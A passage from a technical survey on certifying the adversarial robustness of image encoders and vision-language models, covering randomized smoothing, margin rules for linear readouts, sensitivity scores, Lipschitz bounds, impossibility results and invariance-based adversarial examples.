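Xia and colleagues also put the averaged encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They compared it with FARE and TeCoA, the two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, and attacked the encoders with changes of up to 16/255 in the maximum norm. The table gives LLaVA's results under FOA, an attack that makes a picture's features resemble those of a chosen target picture. "Averaged" refers to the encoder with the denoiser and mapper, averaged over 8 noisy copies of each picture with σ = 0.25.

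| Encoder | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 3.8% | 92% | 1% |
| Original, averaged | 92.4% | 87.2% | 92% | 65% |
| FARE | 93.4% | 24.8% | 85% | 19% |
| FARE, averaged | 93.4% | 66.2% | 85% | 43% |
| TeCoA | 88.2% | 29.0% | 76% | 21% |
| TeCoA, averaged | 88.2% | 58.8% | 75% | 39% |

The classification test has ten classes. For captions, a language model judged whether the new caption was close enough to the original LLaVA's caption for the clean picture. Most of the improvement comes from averaging, which raised accuracy under attack from 3.8% to 70.4% even without the denoiser and mapper.

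These gains are large, but the certificate doesn't cover them. A change of 16/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 image has a Euclidean length of about 24. For CLIP at the same noise level, the average certified radius for a cosine of 0.5 was 0.267, about 90 times smaller. That radius was also computed with 10,000 noisy copies, while the gains were measured with 8.

The robustness in the table is therefore a measurement that depends on the strength of the attacks. The attackers had full access to the encoder, denoiser and mapper, but they kept the attacks' original settings, which were not designed for a defence that adds random noise. An attacker who averages gradients over many noisy copies might do better. With a budget of 32/255, the accuracy of the averaged original encoder fell to 35.2%.

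The tests also show that a higher feature cosine doesn't necessarily make an encoder more useful under attack. In the classification test, TeCoA's features kept an average cosine of 0.626 with their clean versions, slightly above the 0.600 of the averaged original encoder, but accuracy was 29.0% with TeCoA and 87.2% with the averaged encoder. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already shifted TeCoA's features away from those that LLaVA expects. The cosine doesn't measure such a shift because it compares an encoder's features under attack only with the same encoder's clean features.

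Averaging over 8 copies instead of one raised the time per picture only from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, because the language model still runs just once. Using 64 copies took 4.04 seconds, and at the same rate 10,000 copies would take more than nine minutes.

Certifying the generated text remains difficult. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists instruction following and word-by-word generation among the parts that current guarantees mostly don't cover. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) work from the output side and smooth the label that a second model assigns to each response. Their theory allows the second model a limited error rate, and they find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, with little loss in the certified radius.

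## Checking whether a given readout keeps the guarantee

A customer with a feature bound and a linear readout can check in one line whether the bound is small enough to keep the readout's answer fixed.

### Deriving the rule

Let z = g(x) be the clean features and z′ = g(x + δ) the attacked ones. The readout gives class j the score Wⱼ·z, plus a constant if it has one, and class y wins on the clean input. After the attack, the lead of y over j is

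$$s_y(x)-s_j(x) + (W_y-W_j)\cdot(z'-z) \;\ge\; s_y(x)-s_j(x) - \lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2\,\lVert z'-z\rVert_2.$$

The inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The lead therefore stays positive as long as

$$\lVert z'-z\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}.$$

If this holds for every rival j, the label can't change. This is the theorem of Nern and colleagues. As with class prototypes, the customer has to check every rival, not just the runner-up.

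### Two readouts with the same score

In the two-number example, the features at x = (1, 0.2) are (1, 0.02), and a perturbation within a Euclidean budget of 0.3 can move them by at most 0.3. Readout A outputs yes when the first feature exceeds 0.5. A new readout, C, outputs yes when the first feature plus 20 times the second exceeds 0.9.

A and C both score 0.5 on the clean input (1 − 0.5 for A and 1 + 0.4 − 0.9 for C). But A's weight vector, (1, 0), has length 1, while C's, (1, 20), has length 20.02. The rule therefore allows A a displacement of 0.5, which is more than the bound of 0.3, and allows C only 0.025.

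C's output can be flipped. The change δ = (−0.1, −0.25) has length 0.27 and turns the features into (0.9, −0.005). C's sum is then 0.8, which is below 0.9, so C outputs no, while A still outputs yes.

As with readout B, failing the rule doesn't prove that an attack exists. C's boundary is 0.22 away in input space, so no attack with a budget of 0.2 could flip C, yet C would still fail the rule.

### A bound on the loss

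Nern and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on which class wins. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. Score i changes by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ times the feature displacement. Over n images, the average rise in the loss under attack is therefore at most

$$2\,\max_i \lVert W_i\rVert_2 \;\times\; \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert g(x_k+\delta)-g(x_k)\rVert_2.$$

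The second factor, called the adversarial sensitivity score, depends on neither the labels nor the readout. A provider can compute it once from unlabelled images, and the bound then holds for any task on those images. The task affects the bound only through the length of the readout's weights. To cover new images from the same source, the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which is valid only if the readout was not trained on the n images.

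For a yes/no readout with the logistic loss, the factor 2 drops out, and the bound is 0.3 for A and about 6 for C. The true worst-case rises are about 0.12 and 0.31, so the bound correctly ranks C as riskier but greatly overestimates the rises.

Halving every weight in a readout halves the bound on the loss but changes no label. The ratio in the rule for labels also stays the same, because its numerator and denominator both halve. When Nern and colleagues penalized large weights in a readout for CIFAR-10, the length of the longest row of weights fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This fits the theorem, but part of the second drop could come from smaller scores alone, not from more labels staying the same under attack.

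### Tests on three new tasks

Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and removed their last layers. They froze the remaining encoders and trained new linear readouts on ordinary images for three tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery). They ran two 20-step PGD attacks, one against the loss and one against the features. The maximum-norm budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

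| Encoder | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that met the rule | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
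| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

The encoders had sensitivity scores of 1.0 (CIFAR-100) and 1.27 (ImageNet) on the data they were trained on. The ImageNet encoder kept most of its robustness on Intel Image, where its score was about twice the original, and lost nearly all of it on two tasks where its scores were 12 and 42 times the original. Scores are comparable only within one encoder, because each encoder has its own feature scale.

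Every image that met the rule also survived the attack on the loss, but many other images survived without meeting it. With the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, at most a third of the surviving images met the rule. The share of images that met the rule was also unstable. When Nern and colleagues repeated the test with this encoder, it was 11.3% on CIFAR-10, 4.6% on Fashion-MNIST (less than half the earlier figure) and 27.1% on Intel Image.

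The loss bound held in every case but was looser still. For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 encoder, it allows the loss to rise by 8.6, and the attack raised it by 0.74. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 guarantees nothing useful about accuracy.

In a further test, one sensitivity score covered several tasks. Nern and colleagues adversarially trained an encoder to predict the orientation of simple shapes, then added linear readouts for scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The encoder's score was 2.29, compared with 23.8 for an ordinarily trained encoder and 29.25 for an untrained one. For each of the four tasks, they divided the increase in error by the size of the readout's weights. The largest result was 0.10, which is within the bound given by the score.

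### When an attack supplies the displacement

None of the shares in the table is certified, because the rule requires an upper bound on the displacement and PGD gives only a lower bound. A better attack might move the features further. For example, an attack on readout C that stopped after lowering the second input by 0.2 would give a displacement of 0.02, which is below C's limit of 0.025. C would then appear to pass, even though an attacker can flip its output.

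All the images that met the rule survived, but this doesn't close the gap, because survival was also tested with PGD. Nern and colleagues add that accuracy at twice the budget (18.4% on CIFAR-10) was higher than the share of images that met the rule at the original budget, and infer that most of those images would survive the stronger attack. This is plausible but unproven, since the images classified correctly at twice the budget could be different from the ones that met the rule.

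The customer needs a proved bound on the displacement to turn the check into a proof. The second function in REaaS provides one for small encoders, and an encoder built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 provides one for every input. With an averaged encoder, the readout has to compute its scores from the averaged features.

### New kinds of images

Unlike a measured displacement, a proved bound that holds for every input also covers pictures that differ from the training data. The ImageNet encoder shows how large the difference can be. Enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 may have contributed, because it produces blocks of identical pixels that are rare in photographs. Nern and colleagues therefore tried smaller enlargements.

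| Enlarged to | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that met the rule | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| 128 × 128 | 86% | 57% | 0.2% | 12.7 |
| 64 × 64 | 64% | 48% | 0.1% | 8.2 |

Halving the width raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by six points. Yet the sensitivity score fell by only a fifth, and almost no image met the rule. The score is a useful warning but a poor predictor of accuracy, and a customer who relied on it alone would have rejected a fairly robust system.

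Milder shifts have weaker effects. Nern and colleagues blurred the CIFAR-100 pictures by overlaying zoomed copies, then trained a new readout for the CIFAR-100 encoder on the blurred pictures. At the strongest blur, the sensitivity score rose from 0.84 to 1.20. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.9% on clean pictures and from 46.8% to 35.5% under attack. Random noise in the pictures had a similar but weaker effect.

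### Fine-tuning the encoder

Many customers fine-tune the encoder rather than freeze it. They continue to train its weights together with the readout, usually on ordinary images. This changes the encoder, so the old bound no longer applies.

Nern and colleagues compared a frozen encoder with a fine-tuned one. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack with the same budgets as before.

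| Encoder | New task | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

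In the first row, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 23 points but removed nearly all the robustness. The drop in robustness came from the encoder rather than the readout, since the sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93 while the longest row of readout weights shrank from 4.4 to 1.3. Ordinary training does not penalize features for changing under attack.

With the ImageNet encoder, fine-tuning helped on the two tasks where the frozen version had failed. On Fashion-MNIST, training the readout first and then fine-tuning worked best, raising accuracy under attack from zero to 73.9% and cutting the score from 53.2 to 5.1. The benefit of adapting the encoder to unfamiliar pictures seems to have outweighed the damage from ordinary training. The attack budget of 1/255 was also much easier to withstand than 8/255, so these results don't show that fine-tuning would help at the larger budget.

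Fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect against attacks made for the original encoder either. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports that such an attack stayed effective after users fine-tuned the encoder for STL10, and attributes this to how little the encoder's weights changed. Pulfer and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy largely recovered when they retrained all the weights. The outcome probably depends on how much retraining changes the encoder, and a customer can't assume it will change enough.

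### Readouts with more than one layer

The theorems of Nern and colleagues cover only linear readouts. For a readout that is itself a small network, a cruder rule works. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting the mistakes of text classifiers, uses this rule for a readout with two weight matrices. If L is the product of their spectral norms and the activation function between them has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the label stays the same as long as the features move less than the margin divided by 2L. With norms of 3 and 2 and a margin of 0.6, the features may move by less than 0.05. Dividing by √2·L instead is also valid and gives a slightly larger radius.

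That radius applies to the features inside the network. *WARP* doesn't bound how far a change of wording can move those features, so the customer would need a separate bound for the encoder.

The product of norms grows with each added layer and becomes useless for a language model. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when the product is kept small. They modified the attention layers to have a finite bound and limited the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound grow to 10²⁶⁴. Any realistic margin divided by that number is effectively zero.

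The bound probably overstates the model's sensitivity by an enormous factor. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, however unlikely it seems.

Other approaches are only partial so far. Brau and colleagues describe a form of attention that compares tokens by their squared distance and has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows as the text gets longer. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified copies of transformer blocks, states that nobody can currently prove a constant of 1 for every block of a real transformer over all inputs. It proves bounds for a few layers of a small language model, TinyLlama, within a limited region, and assumes the rest. Local bounds like these could eventually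 suit feature guarantees, which need to cover only the features the attacker can reach.

The check is harder still for generated text. Even a model that always picks the most likely token would need a large enough margin at every step, so at all 100 steps for a 100-token caption, because one changed token alters the input to all later steps.

### When robustness carries over from pre-training

The check applies to a finished readout. A provider would also like to know beforehand whether readouts trained on ordinary images will be robust.

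*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions for a two-layer network. In its model, each image combines k of many hidden patterns. If a neuron responds to several patterns, one that is present switches it on, and the attacker can then push it further through the absent ones. If it responds to only one, its threshold blocks small changes to absent patterns.

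Networks whose neurons each respond to one pattern and networks whose neurons mix several fit clean data equally well, so ordinary training can produce either kind. Adversarial training leaves almost no neurons that mix patterns. An attack of size ε then raises the loss by order ε√k, whereas with m patterns per neuron the increase can be about √m times as large. The smaller increase also holds for a new readout trained on clean data, provided that every neuron responds to exactly one pattern and the new task's images mix the same patterns in the same way. This explanation is close to the superposition account of adversarial examples.

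Their experiments used ResNet-18 and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

| Pre-training | Training of the new readout | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, without labels | Ordinary | 83.1% | 39.3% |

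Adversarially training the readout did not make up for a non-robust encoder, while an ordinary readout on a robust encoder kept most of the robustness. These results are a weak test of transfer because the encoder and the readout were both trained on CIFAR-10. Xing and colleagues report similar results after pre-training on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.

Also in 2024, Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, worked out how much data such transfer takes. Suppose a provider trains an encoder adversarially on t tasks with n examples each, and a customer then trains a readout on m examples of a new task. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the tasks are related, the customer's average loss under attack exceeds the best achievable by at most

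$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(H)}{nt}+\frac{d\,C(F)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(F)}{m}}.$$

Here d is the number of input values, k is now the number of features, and C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the encoders and readouts under consideration. C(H) is much larger than C(F), but it is divided by the total number of examples, nt, so a small m is enough for the customer.

The conditions are demanding. All tasks must draw their images from the same distribution, one encoder must suit them all, and the earlier tasks must be diverse enough that an encoder that does well on them also does well on the new task. The customer's readout must also be adversarially trained. Moving from ImageNet to pictures of clothing breaks the first condition.

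*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) removes that last requirement for a simplified transformer. The prompt contains N clean, labelled examples of a new task and one attacked input to classify. The transformer's weights stay fixed, so in effect it builds a linear readout from the examples. The two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and shared covariance Σ, rotated differently for each task.

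Against a Euclidean budget ε, the best weights before rotation are

$$w = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau\,\lVert w\rVert_2=\varepsilon.$$

Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the two variances are 1 and 0.01. Without an attacker, τ is zero and the best weights are (1, 10), which rely heavily on a small but steady feature, as readout C does. They classify 92% of inputs correctly when the inputs are clean and 69% under an attack with a budget of 0.13. For that budget, τ is 0.1 and the best weights are equal, which gives an accuracy of 86% on clean inputs and 82% under attack.

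Kumano proved that a deep enough transformer, adversarially trained on T such tasks, comes within order 1/√T + 1/N of the best possible performance under attack. An ordinarily trained transformer stays a fixed distance from that optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the directions that separate the classes all have the same variance, in which case the clean and robust weights point the same way.

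Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of classes that were absent from pre-training. On the photo dataset Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy more, from 77.4% to 67.0%. The theory covers new tasks only if they share the mean and covariance of the pre-training tasks, and nobody has tried the approach at the scale of current foundation models.

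## Why a bound on feature movement cannot protect every readout

Checking readouts one at a time is slow, so a provider would rather promise that no attacker within the budget can change any readout's answer, including readouts nobody has built yet. If the encoder is deterministic, as ordinary encoders are, the provider can keep this promise for all inputs only if the encoder returns identical features for every input, which makes it useless.

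### Two steps to a constant encoder

The promise is that

$$h(g(x+\delta)) = h(g(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x,\ \text{every } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ and every readout } h.$$

Suppose an attacker can move the features from z to some other vector z′. Now take the readout that answers yes to a feature vector v when

$$(z-z')\cdot v \;>\; \frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2-\lVert z'\rVert_2^2}{2}.$$

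An attacker who moves the features from z to z′ changes the answer of a linear readout whose boundary runs halfway between the two points, because the readout answers yes at z and no at z′.

Any movement of the features, however small, can flip some readout. In the two-number example, the encoder turns x = (1, 0.2) into the features (1, 0.02). With a budget of 0.001, an attacker can lower the second feature to 0.0199, which flips a readout that answers yes when that feature exceeds 0.01995. Every readout is therefore guaranteed to keep its answer at a given input only if no change within the budget moves the features at all.

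Suppose the promise holds at every input in a connected region, where a continuous path joins any two inputs. We can walk along that path in steps no longer than ε. No step changes the features, so the encoder is constant throughout the region.

With a maximum-norm budget of 8 brightness levels per step, 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other, because no pixel has to change by more than 255 levels. An encoder that protected every readout for all images would have to keep the features the same at each step, so it would give a panda and a bus the same features. With a budget of one level, the same argument takes 255 steps.

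As noted earlier, no useful classifier can guarantee the same minimum radius at every input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this with a similar walk. Each certificate covers only one image, so the proof does not support the paper's further conclusions that robustness cannot be certified and that competition results declaring networks robust must be wrong. In the paper's example, a classifier of single numbers switches class at about 0.6946, so the input 0.7 has a valid certified radius of about 0.005, even though an input on the boundary has none.

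The argument limits guarantees for features more than guarantees for labels. A small perturbation can change a classifier's label only near a decision boundary, so an output certificate can hold for most inputs. But the two-number encoder maps any two different inputs to different features, so a guarantee that covers every readout fails at every input.

An encoder could instead be constant within large regions of input space and jump between them, but that would make it a classifier that outputs a code for each region. Izza and Marques-Silva mention classifiers that can abstain, and an encoder could similarly refuse to return features for inputs near the edge of a region. No readout would then receive misleading features, but an attacker could still cause refusals.

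### Inputs in well-separated groups

The path from one input to another can pass through images that no user would ever submit. If the guarantee has to hold only for realistic inputs, and these fall into groups separated by wide gaps, a useful encoder can satisfy it.

The gaps between the groups have to be wider than 2ε. Otherwise, some attacked input could lie within ε of two groups, and its features would have to match those of both. With wider gaps, the encoder can assign one vector to each group and return it for every input within ε of that group, which makes every readout safe.

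Garg and colleagues prove that this is possible for two concentric high-dimensional spheres with radii 1 and R and a budget of (R − 1)/8. With high probability, their features map the inner sphere to one point and the outer sphere to another, apart from a fraction that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. But a readout can recover only which sphere an input is on, not where on the sphere it lies. Similarly, an encoder that returned one vector for all dogs would protect every readout, but none could distinguish a terrier from a spaniel.

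*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) makes a related argument about labels. Some proofs suggest that every defence has adversarial examples, yet robust classifiers exist for natural data. The paper tries to explain this by the concentration of natural data, and notes that almost no certified defence uses this concentration. Its own method builds certified regions from selected training points and can certify larger perturbations than randomized smoothing.

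### How far a useful feature has to move

The points in most datasets are arranged somewhere between isolated groups and a solid region. Garg and colleagues work out how robust a feature can be for a given arrangement of points.

A feature here is a list of n numbers, one for each data point. The numbers must average 0 and their squares must sum to 1, which excludes constant features and fixes the scale. The attacker may move all the points at once, each by up to ε, and δ is the largest resulting change in the list, in Euclidean distance.

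To construct a robust feature, they build a graph that joins two data points whenever the distance between them is at most T. For any list v, the sum over all joined pairs

$$\sum_{(i,j)} (v_i-v_j)^2$$

measures how much the feature differs between neighbours. Their feature is the list that makes this sum as small as possible. The minimum is λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph's Laplacian. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and belongs to the constant list.) λ₂ is zero exactly when the graph consists of separate pieces.

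An attack changes the distance between two points by at most 2ε. The attacked graph therefore has every edge of the graph with threshold T − 2ε, and no edge that is absent from the graph with threshold T + 2ε. If a minus sign marks the eigenvalues of the sparser graph and a plus sign those of the denser one, then

$$\delta \;\le\; 2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}},$$

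apart from a possible flip of every sign in the list. The numerator is small if the attack can hardly change λ₂. The denominator is large if the next-best list is clearly worse than the best one, so that a small change to the graph cannot make them trade places.

Suppose the data form two clusters of equal size. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. The sparser graph, with threshold 4ε, joins every pair of points in the same cluster, and the denser one, with threshold 8ε, has no edge between the clusters. Both values of λ₂ are therefore zero, and so is δ. The feature is 1/√n on one cluster and −1/√n on the other, and no attack within the budget changes it.

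Garg and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every feature with the fixed scale, however it was made. If G joins all points within ε of each other, and no point has more than d neighbours, an inequality in their proof gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2(G)}{d+1}}.$$

To see why, suppose the attacker swaps the two points at the ends of each edge in a set of edges that share no points. No point moves further than ε, so the squared differences across these edges add up to at most δ². By Vizing's theorem, d + 1 such sets can cover all the edges. The sum over the whole graph is therefore at most (d + 1)δ², and by definition it is at least λ₂.

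If all n points lie within ε of each other, λ₂ is n and d is n − 1, so δ is at least 1, the length of the list, and no feature can both vary and be robust. If 1,000 points lie in a row at intervals of ε, λ₂ is about 0.00001 and d is 2, so δ only has to be at least 0.0018.

This result quantifies the walking argument. Whenever steps of at most ε connect all the data, λ₂ is positive and a feature that varies across the data must move along some of those steps. Over a long chain of steps, however, the feature can vary so gradually that it moves very little at each one. Even a tiny movement rules out a guarantee that covers every readout, but it may not affect a readout with some margin.

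The practical evidence is modest. Garg and colleagues tested 45 pairs of handwritten digits. After removing one outlier, they found a correlation of 0.52 between their upper bound and the error of adversarially trained networks under attack. In another test, a linear classifier on 20 spectral features outperformed a small adversarially trained network at larger perturbations, but the attacks had been designed for that network. Encoding a new image also requires comparing it with the whole dataset and computing new eigenvectors. Garg and colleagues describe their lower bound as mainly of theoretical interest, because a useful value would often require an extremely large dataset.

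### Restricting the readouts

A guarantee becomes possible again if it covers fewer readouts. Consider all yes/no readouts whose score has a Lipschitz constant of at most K and is at least m away from zero at the clean input. As shown earlier, a feature bound of ρ limits the movement of such a score to K·ρ, so every readout in this class keeps its answer when

$$m > K\rho.$$

For linear readouts, this leads to the margin rule described earlier.

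The condition cannot be relaxed for the class as a whole. If the features can actually move a distance ρ and m is smaller than K·ρ, some readout in the class flips, namely one whose score falls at rate K in the direction the features move.

In the two-number example, the guarantee covers readout A but not readout B.

A provider can prove ρ but cannot promise that a customer's readout will have enough margin.

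### Scale and direction

Rescaling the features changes the feature bound without making any readout safer. If the provider divides all features by 100, the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.003, but readout A's score shrinks by the same factor, and an attacker can still flip readout B.

Fixing K and m in advance doesn't help. Suppose the provider guarantees protection for all readouts with K = 1 and a score of at least 0.5. After the shrinking, this guarantee is easy to prove, since 0.5 is far more than 0.003. But if no two images had features more than 20 apart before the shrinking, none are more than 0.2 apart after it. A readout with K = 1 that scores 0.5 on one image then scores at least 0.3 on every other, so its answer is yes for every image, and the guarantee covers only readouts like this.

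Relative measures avoid this problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* compares the change in a readout's score with the score itself. For a feature change Δ, the relative change in a score w·z is

$$\frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{|w\cdot z|},$$

while for a readout that measures the distance from z to a class prototype p, it is at most

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\lVert z-p\rVert_2}.$$

Rescaling the features and the prototypes together changes neither ratio.

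The effect of Δ also depends on its direction. Lowering the second feature in the example by 0.03 leaves w·z unchanged if w = (1, 0) but changes it by 150% if w = (0, 1). The same shift increases the distance to a prototype at (0.8, 0.02) by about 1%, although the formula's upper limit is 15%.

A readout can need a direction that contributes little to the total variance of the features. If the two inputs in the example vary equally across the data, the second feature accounts for 1% of that variance. A provider who dropped it would keep the other 99% but make B's task impossible.

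Real models have such directions too. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied four models that answer questions about pictures. For each answer, they found eight directions in the model's internal features that separate the chosen words from their closest competitors. These directions held only 0.46% to 0.80% of the variance. When an attacker changed a picture without changing the answer, the features moved a long way, but more than 99% of the movement lay outside these directions, partly because the attack penalized movement along them. A much smaller movement in the right direction could have changed the answer.

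### A fragile task or a fragile readout

An attack can flip a readout even when the readout is correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label. If the attack budget exceeds ε*(x), some allowed change alters the correct label, and a correct readout has to change with it.

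Readout B is an example if its task is to report whether the second input is positive. At x = (1, 0.2), ε* is 0.2, and the attacker has a budget of 0.3. The attacker can therefore change the correct answer, so a readout that is correct at both the original and perturbed points has to change its answer too. A certificate for B at this budget would guarantee that B makes a mistake somewhere within the budget. A better encoder cannot fix this, and the only remedies are a smaller budget or a different kind of input.

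Readout C, which adds 20 times the second feature to the first, can fail for another reason. Suppose its task is to report whether the first input exceeds 0.5, and C relies on the second feature only because it usually agreed with the label in training. The attack described earlier turns the input into (0.9, −0.05), for which the correct answer is still yes, but C outputs no. Here the customer can fix this by switching to readout A, which uses the same encoder and stays correct.

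If the encoder had kept only the second input, no readout could solve this task robustly, so the provider would have to change the encoder. The feature bound doesn't show which of these problems a customer has, because that depends on the correct labels.

### Features that move too little

A provider who only tries to reduce feature movement risks the opposite error, in which the features barely respond when the content of an image changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) use the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs changed so that a person would give them a new label while the network's features or outputs stay the same.

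To find them, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its output consists of 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the scores of one ImageNet picture with the other numbers of a second picture and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could do this for almost any pair, although the network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 gave similar results, but the scores matched only approximately.

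These changes had no size limit, so they do not contradict any robustness certificate. They show how much a readout loses when it uses only the class scores. On handwritten digits, a second classifier trained on the numbers the original ignored was more accurate than the original. A provider who releases an earlier layer may therefore preserve information that the final scores lack.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more evidence than it needs. They added to each training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. When they removed that pixel at test time, a ResNet's error rate rose from zero to 73.8%, while the reversible network's error rate was 57.1%. Training the reversible network with a loss that penalized class information in the ignored numbers reduced its error rate to 34.7%.

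Tramèr and colleagues showed that a classifier can wrongly keep its original label even when an image changes within the certified budget. They took a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for maximum-norm changes of up to 0.4. An algorithm altered 100 test digits within that budget to look like other digits, and people gave 37 of them a new label. The classifier kept the original label for 96 of the 100 and agreed with people on 63. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

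The proof behind the certificate is correct, since the model's label stays the same under every change within the budget. The mistake is to assume that all these changes preserve the digit. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, because we could use such a measure to label any image by its nearest labelled example.

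Robust training made the problem worse. On digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched the people's 33% of the time, while the labels from a network adversarially trained against changes of up to that size never did. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reported the same pattern.

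The usual tests don't detect this problem because the digits in the test set are well separated. A classifier can assign the same label across a wide region around each group of digits and still score highly, as long as no test image lies in the gaps between groups. But people can recognize many of the digits that lie in those gaps. An encoder that satisfies its bound on feature movement by relying on gaps in a dataset has the same weakness.

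A budget of 0.4 is about 102 brightness levels, far more than the usual 8 for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, and that 32/255 is enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. Changes of 8/255 probably alter what an image shows less often. They also caution that their results concern labels and imply nothing about feature layers, and they cite a study that found robust networks rarely give similar scores to images with different content.

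Training can reduce both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement with people, though networks trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of example when a network trains on both at once. The paper used human labels after finding that an earlier algorithm for generating invariance-based examples often assumed the wrong labels.

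### Confidence scores under attack

The impossibility argument relies on a readout chosen to fail. In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested readouts that people use in practice. Each was a single number estimating how likely the model's answer is to be correct, the kind of score systems use to decide whether to accept an answer or refer it to a person. The attacker could change the picture by up to 8/255 in the maximum norm but had to leave every character of the answer the same.

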